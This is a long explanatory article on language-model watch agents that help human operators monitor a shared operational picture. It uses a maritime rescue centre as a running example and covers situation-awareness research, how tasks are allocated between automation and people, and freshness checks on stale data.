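# Language-model agents that help human operators watch a shared operational picture

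## What a shared operational picture is and what operators need from it

An operational picture, or common operational picture, is a display of positions, states and reports that several people use at once. It is usually a map or diagram that changes as information comes in. The term comes from the armed forces, whose headquarters staff once kept the picture by hand on a paper map, with symbols for friendly troops, enemy troops, bridges and roads. Software now draws most of it. Rescue services, power stations and computer security teams rely on the same kind of display, though they may call it something else. The operator is the person on duty who watches the display and decides or advises on action.

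Operators have recently begun to get help from watch agents. A watch agent is a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with tools and a memory. It repeatedly reads the feeds behind the picture and reports to the operator, for example when two sources disagree about a ship's position or a vessel has not made a promised call. How useful this is depends on what operators already get from the picture and where it falls short.

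### Where people work from one

A military headquarters uses its picture mostly to follow things that move, and a warship's operations room does the same on a smaller scale. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of a frigate's operations room in a Royal Navy simulator, where an observer sat behind the officers and listened to every radio exchange through the console. Picture compilers and their supervisors identify and classify new contacts. Two warfare officers then judge which contacts are threats and allocate weapons to them. Most of the communication is by voice, and the two officers have access to 20 external radio circuits, so a good deal of what the crew knows never appears as a symbol on a screen.

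Officials coordinate the response to a flood or a wildfire from an emergency operations centre. The centre's picture draws on situation reports, aerial photographs and whatever else the agencies involved send in. FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006), guidance from the US federal emergency agency, calls for integrated systems for communication and information management. FIRESCOPE (2016), which represents California's fire services, described how, without such systems, crews helping a neighbouring agency fall back on paper maps, radio and face-to-face meetings because their software, though as capable as their hosts', cannot exchange data with it. FIRESCOPE recommended a minimum set of data for every platform to share.

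In a plant control room, the picture is a diagram of pumps, valves and tanks with live readings and a list of alarms. The operator's main worry is whether a reading reflects the plant or a broken sensor. In a security operations centre, where staff watch an organisation's computers and networks, the picture shows machines, user accounts and events such as logins and file transfers. These staff face a difficulty that plant operators don't, because intruders try hard to look like ordinary users.

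A maritime rescue coordination centre is a convenient running example because it is civilian and draws on only four kinds of source. Ships' transponders broadcast identity, position, course and speed, every few seconds when a large ship is under way, but many small boats don't carry one. Coastal radar can detect boats with or without transponders, but it doesn't identify them. The radio log contains officers' typed notes on voice calls. Weather reports give wind, waves and the forecast. On a quiet night, one watch officer may have to combine all four sources alone.

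### How software and people build the picture

Most moving symbols on such a display are tracks. A track is a running estimate of one object's position, course and speed, which software builds from repeated detections. When a new detection arrives, the software converts it to the common coordinates and clock, then compares it with where each existing track should be. If the detection is close enough to a track, the software assigns it to that track and adjusts the estimate. If it isn't close to any track, the software opens a new one. Ideally, each object has one symbol. A US military programme that began in 1998 aimed at an air picture in which every aircraft would have exactly one track number.

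Fixed-sensor readings are easier to handle than text because each one is a number with a time and a place. A radio call has no coordinates that the tracking software can use, so a person reads or hears it and then places a symbol, types a note next to one, or does nothing.

The adjustment step explains how a neat display can be wrong. Suppose a transponder puts a boat 6.0 nautical miles along the coast with a typical error of 0.05, and radar puts it at 7.0 with a typical error of 0.2. A standard way to combine two independent measurements weights each by the inverse of its squared error:

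$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}}$$

The weights come to 400 and 25, the merged position to 6.06 miles, and its error to just under 0.05 miles, slightly better than the better instrument. But the formula for the error ignores the distance between the two readings. Here they are almost five standard deviations apart, which nearly always means that one instrument is wrong or that there are two boats, yet the formula still gives a single position with a small error. Systems therefore check the gap before merging. A check that is too strict shows one boat as two symbols, while one that is too loose shows two boats as one. Positions also become less accurate with age. If a ship is making 15 knots, a position twelve minutes old is three miles out.

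Operators who share a picture all see the same dot, so their agreement about it is not evidence that it is right. Having several sensors doesn't always help, because they can fail together. *State-of-Science*, a review of research on awareness by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, discusses the loss of Air France flight 447. The aircraft had three tubes that measured airspeed independently, and ice blocked all three. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew took over without knowing why it had disconnected or what state the aircraft was in.

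People can also read the same data differently. Adelman and colleagues (1996) reported that the engagement decisions of Patriot air defence officers differed by as much as five-fold depending on the order in which they received information. Position in the organisation also has an effect. Saner et al. (2009) measured shared awareness in a military command structure and found that it was better the further people were from the central hub team.

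### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Operators need situation awareness from the picture. The usual account of it is the three-level definition that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988. A fishing boat in trouble at night gives an example of each level.

1. Perception is taking in the relevant facts. The watch officer sees that a boat's transponder shows it three miles off a rocky shore, moving at 1.5 knots.
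2. Comprehension is knowing what those facts mean for the task at hand. The radio log has an entry about engine trouble and the wind is blowing towards land, so the officer realises that the boat is drifting, though its speed would be normal for a boat that was fishing.
3. Projection is working out what comes next. At 1.5 knots the boat reaches the rocks in two hours. If the lifeboat needs 50 minutes to get there, the officer has 70 minutes in which to launch it.

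Most displays do well at the first level and leave the others to the operator. In the example, every fact was already somewhere in the centre, but somebody had to combine the log entry, the wind and the speed to notice the drift.

Operators also need to know how far to trust their own grasp of events. Among the combinations of awareness and confidence that Endsley considers, the dangerous one is poor awareness with high confidence. People who know that their awareness is poor look for more information or act cautiously, while those who are wrong but confident act boldly and lead others to do the same. An exercise that Taylor, Endsley and Henderson ran in 1996 shows one way this can happen. Some teams watched a video of their mission beforehand. They performed very well when events matched the video, but were far more likely than the other teams to fall into traps that the organisers had set.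 In the weaker teams, members who held contradictory information tended to keep it to themselves and go along with the group.

### The dispute over shared awareness

Several people usually work from one picture, and researchers disagree about what it means for them to share awareness. Endsley treats awareness as something in people's heads. A team has it when each member knows the information their own job requires, and members share it to the extent that their awareness matches where they need the same information. For example, the watch officer and the helicopter coordinator must both know where the casualty is, but only the coordinator needs to know the helicopter's fuel state.

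Stanton and colleagues conclude that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and devices. In their example, a fire-fighter carries a gas analyser into a building, and the analyser detects that the gas has passed a threshold. The fire-fighter reads the meter, concludes that there is a risk and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander sees the pause and orders the crew out. Each of them has different information and no one explains anything, but the commander still makes the right decision. Stanton and colleagues therefore argue that the parts of the system need compatible knowledge more than identical knowledge. Trying to make everyone share everything could direct attention to the wrong parts of the task.

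Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist of work, gives a sharper example in his study of airline cockpits. On the descent he described, the pilots must slow the aircraft from 245 knots to 227, 177, 152 and finally 128, changing the shape of the wing at each step. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots look them up in advance and mark them with small pointers, called speed bugs, on the rim of the airspeed dial. In a later review, Stanton and colleagues point out that pilots asked for those speeds during the descent could not give them. The pilots would score poorly on a test of recall, although the cockpit as a whole has the speeds where they need them. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner ask what it means for a team of hundreds or thousands of people spread over a network to be aware of a critical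 change.

Endsley replied in 2015, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it. She also objected that if awareness is a property of the system, it seems to be sufficient for the needed knowledge to be somewhere in the system, even if the person who has to act lacks it. Stanton and other defenders of the system view answer that this misrepresents their theory, which requires information to reach the right agent at the right time. An entry that sits unread in the radio log is therefore a failure on their theory as well.

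That narrows the disagreement considerably. In the case of the unread entry, Endsley would say that the officer lacked awareness, and Stanton would say that the link between log and officer broke, but both would want the problem fixed. They differ more over what to build. If shared awareness means that everyone knows the same facts, a watch agent should send the same message to everybody whose requirements overlap. If it means that people's knowledge is compatible, the agent should tell the helicopter coordinator one thing and the lifeboat station another, and somebody must check that the two messages fit together. They also differ over measurement. Endsley questions individuals about what they know, while Stanton traces the exchanges between people and devices.

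The review by Stanton and colleagues concludes that both accounts are useful, the individual one for stable tasks with a known right answer and the system one where many people and machines interact. That seems reasonable, but in a rescue centre one officer orders the launch and will have to justify it, so what that officer understood matters for that decision.

### What a watch agent adds to an alarm

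A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A model that does this well enough can also answer questions, summarise and follow instructions. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The window has to hold the model's instructions, the latest reports and its own earlier output, and anything outside it does not affect the answer.

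By itself, a language model only produces text. *SHM-Agents* (2026), which describes a research system for monitoring the condition of structures, gives this as the reason for building agents, which connect a model to outside tools. To make a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance for the last hour of radar data around a position. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that runs in this loop, with some memory of earlier steps, until it reaches its goal or stops to ask a person.

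Rule-based alarms are much older and simpler. An engineer writes down a condition, such as a tank level above 90 per cent or a ship inside a closed area, and the alarm sounds when the condition holds. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, points out that somebody had to foresee the condition and code it before the system went into use. An agent can take a new goal in plain language during an operation, and can read radio transcripts and operators' notes alongside sensor data. Davidovic imagines a drone feed that shows four vehicles, a patrol that reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel. Older software would tend to average or discard the conflicting items, whereas an agent could treat the mismatch as informative.

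At 01:50 an officer in the rescue centre logs that a skipper is going to clear a blocked fuel filter and will call back in twenty minutes. The skipper doesn't call. An alarm for transponder silence does not go off, because the transponder is working. An alarm for low speed would be little help, since it would also go off for half the fishing fleet. An agent that reads the log can notice at 02:15 that the call is overdue, check the boat's speed and the wind, and tell the officer that the boat may be drifting ashore.

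Davidovic's examples describe what such agents could do, without measurements, and one also shows a risk. Radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a camera gives 38, and the agent concludes that both are following the same vehicle with different delays and angles. Usually that would be right, but when it is wrong, the agent hides a real contradiction from the operator. Davidovic concludes that in lethal military use, agents that fuse data take over so much of the interpretation that human judgment loses its force, and that their use there cannot be justified. Officers in a rescue centre don't select targets, but they can lose control of the interpretation in the same way. Simple alarms at least fail predictably, because the same input always gives the same result and an engineer can test a threshold in an afternoon.

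An alert is a message that the agent pushes to the operator unprompted. Four terms describe how alerts, and the people who receive them, go right or wrong:

- A hit is an alert on a real problem.
- A miss is a real problem that brings no alert.
- A false alarm is an alert where there is no problem.
- Overtrust is relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants.

### How far deployment has come

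The most prominent deployment in 2026 is the Agent Network, which the US Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, launched on 25 June. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on command software from Palantir, which makes the department's Maven Smart System, and on agent-coordination software from a smaller firm, Lumbra. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and units are to draw agents from a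 common network instead of each building its own.

The announcement states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises rigorous testing during development and fielding but gives no figures for accuracy, misses or false alarms. The claim about speed is also hard to reconcile with the claim about control, because options may arrive in seconds, but a commander needs as long as before to check the evidence behind them unless the system speeds up the checking too.

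Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and works much like a security operations centre, is moving in smaller steps. It began in April 2026 with agents for a handful of roles and now aims to reproduce an entire cyber protection team in agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that for each task, staff ask whether the agent may do it alone or a human should check. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that for now all work has a human in the loop. The human teams check the agents' work daily and retrain the agents where necessary.

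The civil examples are research systems. *SHM-Agents* is the closest to a plant control room because it also uses sensors to monitor the state of fixed equipment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers assistants that researchers have proposed for flight operations. One group treated the order in which arriving aircraft land as a language-modelling problem, and in experiments their model could reduce both conflicts and total delay, even at airports where traditional methods struggle. According to the survey, an operational assistant, unlike a booking chatbot, must connect to flight databases, weather feeds and slot-allocation systems, and must be evaluated on measures such as conflict rate and delay as well as the quality of its answers.

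Telecommunications and computing networks have their own control rooms, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) surveys agents that help with monitoring and diagnosis there. It describes the attraction as a single loop that "reads, reasons, and acts" across work that operators now do in fragments. It also notes that the standard designs for tool use came from general language-model research, where people rarely discuss their operational risks.

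## Deciding which tasks the agent takes and which the operator keeps

A rescue centre could hand a watch agent almost any part of the watch officer's work, from tidying radar tracks to ordering a lifeboat out. Which tasks it should hand over depends partly on how well the agent does each one. It also depends on the officer, because people who have stopped doing a task tend to be slow to notice when a machine gets it wrong. Researchers were studying this problem in aircraft and power stations decades before watch agents existed, and they still disagree about how much it affects experienced crews.

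### Four stages of a task

Most of this research divides work into the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A watch agent could have a job at each stage.

1. Acquiring information means collecting and filtering it. The agent merges two tracks that belong to the same boat.
2. Analysing information means working out what it adds up to. The agent flags that a boat's transponder and the radar put it in two different places.
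3. Selecting a decision means choosing between possible actions. The agent ranks the areas in which to search for a missing dinghy.
4. Acting means carrying out the choice. The agent dispatches the lifeboat.

The first example is a borderline case, since it takes some analysis to conclude that two symbols are one boat.

A machine can also do more or less of the work within a stage. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the example of a cockpit collision warning. To help with assessment, the system can display all the nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. To help with the decision, it can offer a choice between climbing and turning, or order a climb.

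The degree of automation combines the two scales. It rises when the machine moves on to a later stage or does more within a stage. Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked this way. For example, if one agent merges every track by itself but never recommends anything, and another leaves the tracks alone but suggests three search areas, neither can be called more automated. A centre can also set the level of automation separately for each stage, so it might automate diagnosis fully and have the officer decide unaided.

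### What 18 experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Few reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings).

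| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped in routine work and hurt when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The workload result is weak, and in two experiments workload clearly rose with automation. Awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, rose in two and did not change in four.

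Performance after a breakdown suffered most when help moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of help, the figure was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions keep track of the situation as a by-product, and lose track when the machine chooses for them. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because at least two of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown. Ranks also show only that one condition was worse than another, not by how much.

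In an experiment that Wickens describes, people steered a simulated NASA robot arm to a target in one of three ways: by hand, by hand with an orange line on the display that marked the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practiced for several hours and did six runs without a fault, but on the seventh run the coordinates were wrong and the path led into a table. The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy when the coordinates were right, and the worst results when they were wrong. The line alone also improved routine performance, and it did little harm on the seventh run because the people using it were still moving the arm themselves and could see where it was going.

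### Why people respond late

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists, and varied how much control the operators kept. When the expert system failed, operators with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including boredom and lost skill, and concluded that the most likely one was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a machine work out a route can follow along without taking in much of the information they would need to work it out themselves. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem.

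Automation has caused trouble for experienced professionals too. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot noticed nothing until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

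The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but the tasks they can't automate, which are often the hardest, stay with the operators. Operators then get less practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens. They must also check a system that designers installed because it does the work better than operators do. A watch agent could easily produce the same result. If it handles every ordinary drifting boat, the officer will meet the strange cases without recent practice on normal ones.

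Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear coloured boxes that were moving towards the centre of a screen, dividing the work with a computer in ten ways. The students let the most boxes through when they worked without any help. They cleared the most when they made the plan and the computer helped to carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped to draw up the options. Clearing boxes is very different from running a rescue, but the result suggests that help with carrying out a decision can be more useful than help with making it.

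### The challenge from the control room

Most of this evidence comes from students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the lumberjack effect may hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours, but that this would be weak evidence that it holds for complex work.

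In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures by hand and with three increasing degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Workload and the crews' handling of faults did not change.

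*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also reviews earlier simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. Specialists searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the situation and found 17 probable cases, but the expected drop in performance did not occur. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but made no difference when something failed. Most of the participants in that study, however, were engineers working alone.

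In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, with five objections to the experiment with licensed crews:

- The fault was a valve in the plant that failed to close. The support system itself kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the support fails.
- The measure of awareness asked which readings were important. Operators can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
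- Crews rated their out-of-the-loop difficulties as worse with more automation, and the experimenters gave this little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

The second and fourth objections seem right. The rise in awareness was also only just significant (p = 0.05), while the effect on the crews' own ratings was much clearer. The first objection is a more doubtful criticism of the experiment, and even some defenders of the lumberjack effect reject it, because operators often have to deal with a broken part underneath working automation. But it matters a lot for a watch agent, which will usually fail by being wrong itself, for instance by merging two boats into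 one. Neither experiment tested that kind of failure on the right kind of people, since the robot-arm experiment used the wrong people and the nuclear experiment tested a different failure. A lone officer on a night watch also has other work competing for attention, unlike a crew working through a procedure.

The evidence that automation helps with routine work looks solid. The evidence that people perform worse when it fails is good for novices, but thinner and mixed for professionals. In one experiment reported by Wickens, though, people with air traffic control experience did much worse the first time their aid gave bad advice. A centre therefore has reason to be careful once the agent starts choosing actions, and much less reason to worry while it reads, compares and calculates.

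### The case for giving the agent more

Older research assumed that designers have to leave most interpretation to people, but that assumption is weaker now that language models diagnose many faults well. An agent can check the log against the weather for forty boats at once, and an officer who does all the analysis alone will miss some connections. The agent's errors should be compared with those of one tired person at four in the morning.

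How good the agent has to be depends on the task. Suppose that acting alone saves *g* minutes when the agent is right and costs *L* minutes when it is wrong. If the agent is right with probability *p*, it saves time on average when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+g}$$

If an officer needs two minutes to review a proposed lifeboat launch, and a wrong launch ties up the boat for 90 minutes, the agent has to be right almost 98 per cent of the time before letting it launch without review saves time. For merging tracks, if each correct merge saves 20 seconds and a wrong one takes a minute to notice and undo, 75 per cent is enough. But if one wrong merge in ten goes unnoticed for an hour, the average loss rises to 6.9 minutes and the agent needs to be right about 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and minutes are a crude measure when somebody is in the water, but they show how much the required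 accuracy depends on the officer catching mistakes. That ability may fade as the agent improves and mistakes become rare.

A better display might protect it. In the air traffic control experiment, 48 people used an aid that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. After a series of good suggestions, it gave one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft in profile, so they could see the heights for themselves, and they coped far better with this first bad suggestion than the others did. However, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled single components, but not when it took over the steps of a procedure. They advise caution about extending the principle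 to automation that behaves like an agent.

### The case for an agent that only reads

An agent with read-only access can query the feeds behind the picture but has no tool that changes the picture, transmits a message or controls equipment. This is attractive mainly because an engineer can verify these limits by checking a short list of tools, without having to check everything a language model might conclude, which would be impossible. If the agent wrongly concludes that a fishing boat is adrift, a wrong message appears on a screen, but no lifeboat launches unless a person sends it.

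One experiment with pilots supports leaving the last step to the operator. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified a target, and the pilot controlled the weapon release. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task than under full automation.

Read-only access, however, blocks only the fourth stage, taking action, and still lets the agent do the third, choosing an action. An agent that recommends a single search area has already reached the stage where the meta-analysis found the greatest harm, even if it can't send a boat there. An officer who only approves recommendations is following another controller's actions and agreeing or disagreeing with them, which Kaber and Endsley call passive information processing. The officer has real authority only if they make some of the choices themselves.

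### An allocation for the rescue centre

The table below is for a night watch with one officer. The agent has read-only access to the transponders, radar, radio log and weather reports, and it can add markings to a separate display layer that the officer can switch off.

| Task | Stage | The agent | The officer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicate tracks | Acquiring | Merges them on its own layer | Accepts or splits the merge on the shared picture | Merges are frequent and easy to undo, but a wrong one hides a boat |
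| Watch for overdue calls | Acquiring | Does this alone, all night | Deals with the calls that are overdue | A call that never comes leaves nothing on the screen to notice |
| Flag contradictions | Analysing | Shows both items with their sources and times | Decides which source to believe | The agent can compare far more items, but every later step depends on which one is right |
| Estimate drift | Analysing | Calculates the time to shore and lists the inputs | Checks the inputs, and sometimes does a case by hand | The sum is routine, and occasional practice keeps up the skill |
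| Rank search areas | Selecting | Shows its ranking after the officer has marked an area | Marks a first choice, then compares | Choosing first keeps the officer active where the risk of passivity is greatest |
| Decide on a launch | Selecting | Lists the available boats and their travel times | Decides | A wrong launch can leave the coast uncovered for an hour or more |
| Send the launch order | Acting | Drafts the message from the officer's decision | Reads it and sends it | Drafting saves time and leaves the choice alone |

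Officers are most likely to object to having to mark a search area before they can see the agent's ranking. This step takes perhaps half a minute, which is a short delay when a boat has two hours before it reaches the rocks. The delay may be too long when a swimmer is in cold water, so the display should also show the ranking on request.

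## Giving the agent a current and traceable view of the situation

A watch agent can only do the tasks in that table if it has an up-to-date view of the sea. Boats move, the wind shifts and people talk on the radio continuously, but a language model works in separate calls. Each call gives it a text description of the situation at one moment, and it can't learn of new events while it writes its answer unless other software interrupts it. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, calls this a synchrony mismatch and argues that good design can reduce it but can't remove it.

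Training does little to prepare models for a changing situation. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that in ordinary training the environment stands still while the model reasons. That suits programming, because files do not usually change during that time, but it is a poor match for tracking boats, which can move while the model reasons.

### The watch loop

Software around the model turns the separate calls into something like a continuous watch. One round of the loop has six steps.

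1. **Trigger.** An event, such as a new alarm or log entry, starts a round, or a timer does. Events make the agent quick, and the timer picks up slow changes that no alarm covers.
2. **State summary.** Ordinary software reads the feeds and writes a short description of the situation, because the raw data for a whole coast would overflow the context window.
3. **Model call.** The model receives the summary and its standing instructions.
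4. **Tool queries.** The model requests whatever the summary lacks, such as the latest wind reading. The results are newer than the summary, so the model is now reasoning from items of different ages.
5. **Freshness check.** Before a message reaches the operator, software compares the facts behind it with the feeds as they are now. It stops or corrects the message if those facts have changed or are stale, meaning older than the limit set for their use.
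6. **Log.** Software stores what the model received, what it queried and what it produced, including the rounds that ended without an alert.

### How a sound answer arrives late

Take the boat whose skipper promised to call back by 02:10. The timer starts a round at 02:15.

| Time | What happens | What the model has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:50 | The transponder reports 1.5 knots towards the shore | |
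| 02:15:00 | The round starts and software builds the summary | A speed that is 10 seconds old |
| 02:15:15 | The model queries the wind, which is blowing onshore | A current wind reading and a speed that is 25 seconds old |
| 02:15:30 | The skipper restarts the engine and heads out to sea | The same speed, now wrong |
| 02:16:00 | The model finishes: the boat is adrift and two hours from the rocks | A speed that is 70 seconds old |
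| 02:21:00 | The officer ends a phone call and reads the alert | |

The reasoning is correct for 02:15:00, but the alert is wrong when it appears. A freshness check at 02:16 would catch this, because the boat's speed and heading have changed by then. If the skipper had instead restarted the engine at 02:18, the check would have passed and the officer would still have read a wrong alert at 02:21.

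These are two different delays, and Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, separate them. If someone last verified a fact at time $t_v$, the model decides at $t_d$ and a person acts at $t_a$, then the age of the fact at the moment of action is

$$t_a - t_v = (t_d - t_v) + (t_a - t_d)$$

Faster feeds give the agent fresher information when it answers, but they don't shorten the time the officer then takes to act. If a fact stops being true at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance that it still holds after a time $\tau$ is $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. Suppose skippers with a blocked filter take 40 minutes on average to restart, the agent's information is one minute old when it answers, and the officer acts nine minutes later. The chance that the boat is still adrift when the officer acts is $e^{-10/40}$, or 78 per cent. With perfectly fresh data it would be $e^{-9/40}$,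 or 80 per cent. A constant rate is a crude assumption for a repair, but the comparison shows how little a rescue centre would gain from faster feeds if nobody watched what happened after the alert.

The model's own slowness matters more when events move fast. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play six types of computer game, including Tetris and Snake. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per answer, and a model called Jev took half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six types when the game paused for each answer, but when the game kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) found the same pattern with 100 short games. GPT-6 Astra passed 9 per cent of them live, 57 per cent when they ran 64 times slower and 75 per cent when they paused. Letting it reason for longer barely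 helped in live play.

An agent can take a minute to reason about a boat that will drift onto rocks in two hours, but two ferries on converging courses may need a faster response. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) recommends that the amount of reasoning should depend on the time available as well as the difficulty of the problem. Another approach is to divide the work between fast and slow reasoning. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), a system that combined quick reactions with slower planning did better than either alone as time pressure rose. Pan and colleagues had the slow model study the fast one's failures between games and write instructions for it, which raised Jev's average from 13.5 to 24.2. Similarly, a rescue centre could use its strongest model between watches to draft simple rules, which ordinary software could apply immediately once an engineer had reviewed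 them.

### What the freshness check should test

A check for whether anything has changed since the agent read the data would fail every time on a ship's track, because a new position arrives every few seconds. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in computer operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In each trial, something changed between the agent's reading and its action, and sometimes the change was harmless. A check for a new version of the record blocked 80 per cent of the harmless cases. A check of only the facts that made the action safe blocked none of them, and it let no unsafe action through under the conditions it was written for. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its list of facts did not cover, the check missed all five.

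For the drifting boat, the facts to test are its speed, its heading and whether the skipper has called. Someone has to write such a list for each kind of alert, and the lists will leave out some relevant facts.

The software should also do the timekeeping. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that the model said it had read, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe actions, because some models wrote down the wrong number. When the software recorded the number itself, no decisions did. The models' stated confidence could not replace a check because it was nearly always high and barely differed between safe and unsafe proposals. These were mostly small models, but the weakness with time is more general. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents misjudge when enough time has passed to need a fresh query, and *ChronoState* (2026) describes how this leads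 them to rely on old information or repeat queries unnecessarily. The summary should therefore state the current time and the age of every item.

The situation can still change between the alert and the action. Merimi and colleagues propose a ledger of open decisions. When the model makes a decision, it also writes three to eight watch conditions, which are events that would invalidate the decision. Software then compares each new item of news with those conditions and calls the model again if one matches. For the drifting boat, the conditions might be a speed above three knots, a call from the skipper or another vessel alongside.

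Tests of this approach used invented decisions, such as a restaurant booking that a power cut at a distant substation would spoil. Half of the decisions in the hardest set needed to change, so a model that received no further news was right half the time. Watch conditions delivered 92 per cent of the news that mattered, along with 20 misleading items. Matching news against all the background facts delivered everything that mattered, but with 89 misleading items. When the important news did arrive, the models changed their decision in at least 91 per cent of cases. However, several models were poor at judging when a disruption applied, and dropped sound plans because of problems that would have ended before they affected the plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of those plans. On a night watch, a model making this mistake would withdraw an alert that was still correct.

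### A test on a simulated chemical plant

The most complete trial of such a loop so far used a simulated chemical plant. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) placed a language model above the basic controls of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering. These controls keep pressures, temperatures and tank levels near their targets in normal conditions, and the model's job was to handle situations they could not.

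Software called the model whenever a new alarm went off, and otherwise every two hours, with at least 15 minutes between calls and at most 12 calls in a 48-hour episode. The model received a state summary, chose one diagnosis from a list of twelve and proposed one action. It could change a target, switch on one of two protective control systems, run a prepared procedure, do nothing or shut the plant down, but it could not move a valve directly. Before proposing an action, the model could test it in a simulation that did not include the actual disturbance. A separate program checked each proposal.

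Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios, each with three different patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. Five scenarios needed no action, five would drive the plant to an emergency stop under basic control, and three required a change of product grade that the basic controls could not follow.

| Control above the basic layer | Episodes kept within limits | Correct cause named at least once | Model cost per episode |
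|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 39 | | |
| Advanced control designed by experts | 39 of 39 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 of 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 of 39 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

Basic control failed in all 15 dangerous episodes, and Sonnet 5 at high effort saved all 15. A table of fixed rules, such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical, also saved all 15 using the same summary and actions as the model. Alhazmi wrote the rules from general practice. Keeping this plant running did not require a language model, because the remedy was always to switch on protection that the basic setup had left off.

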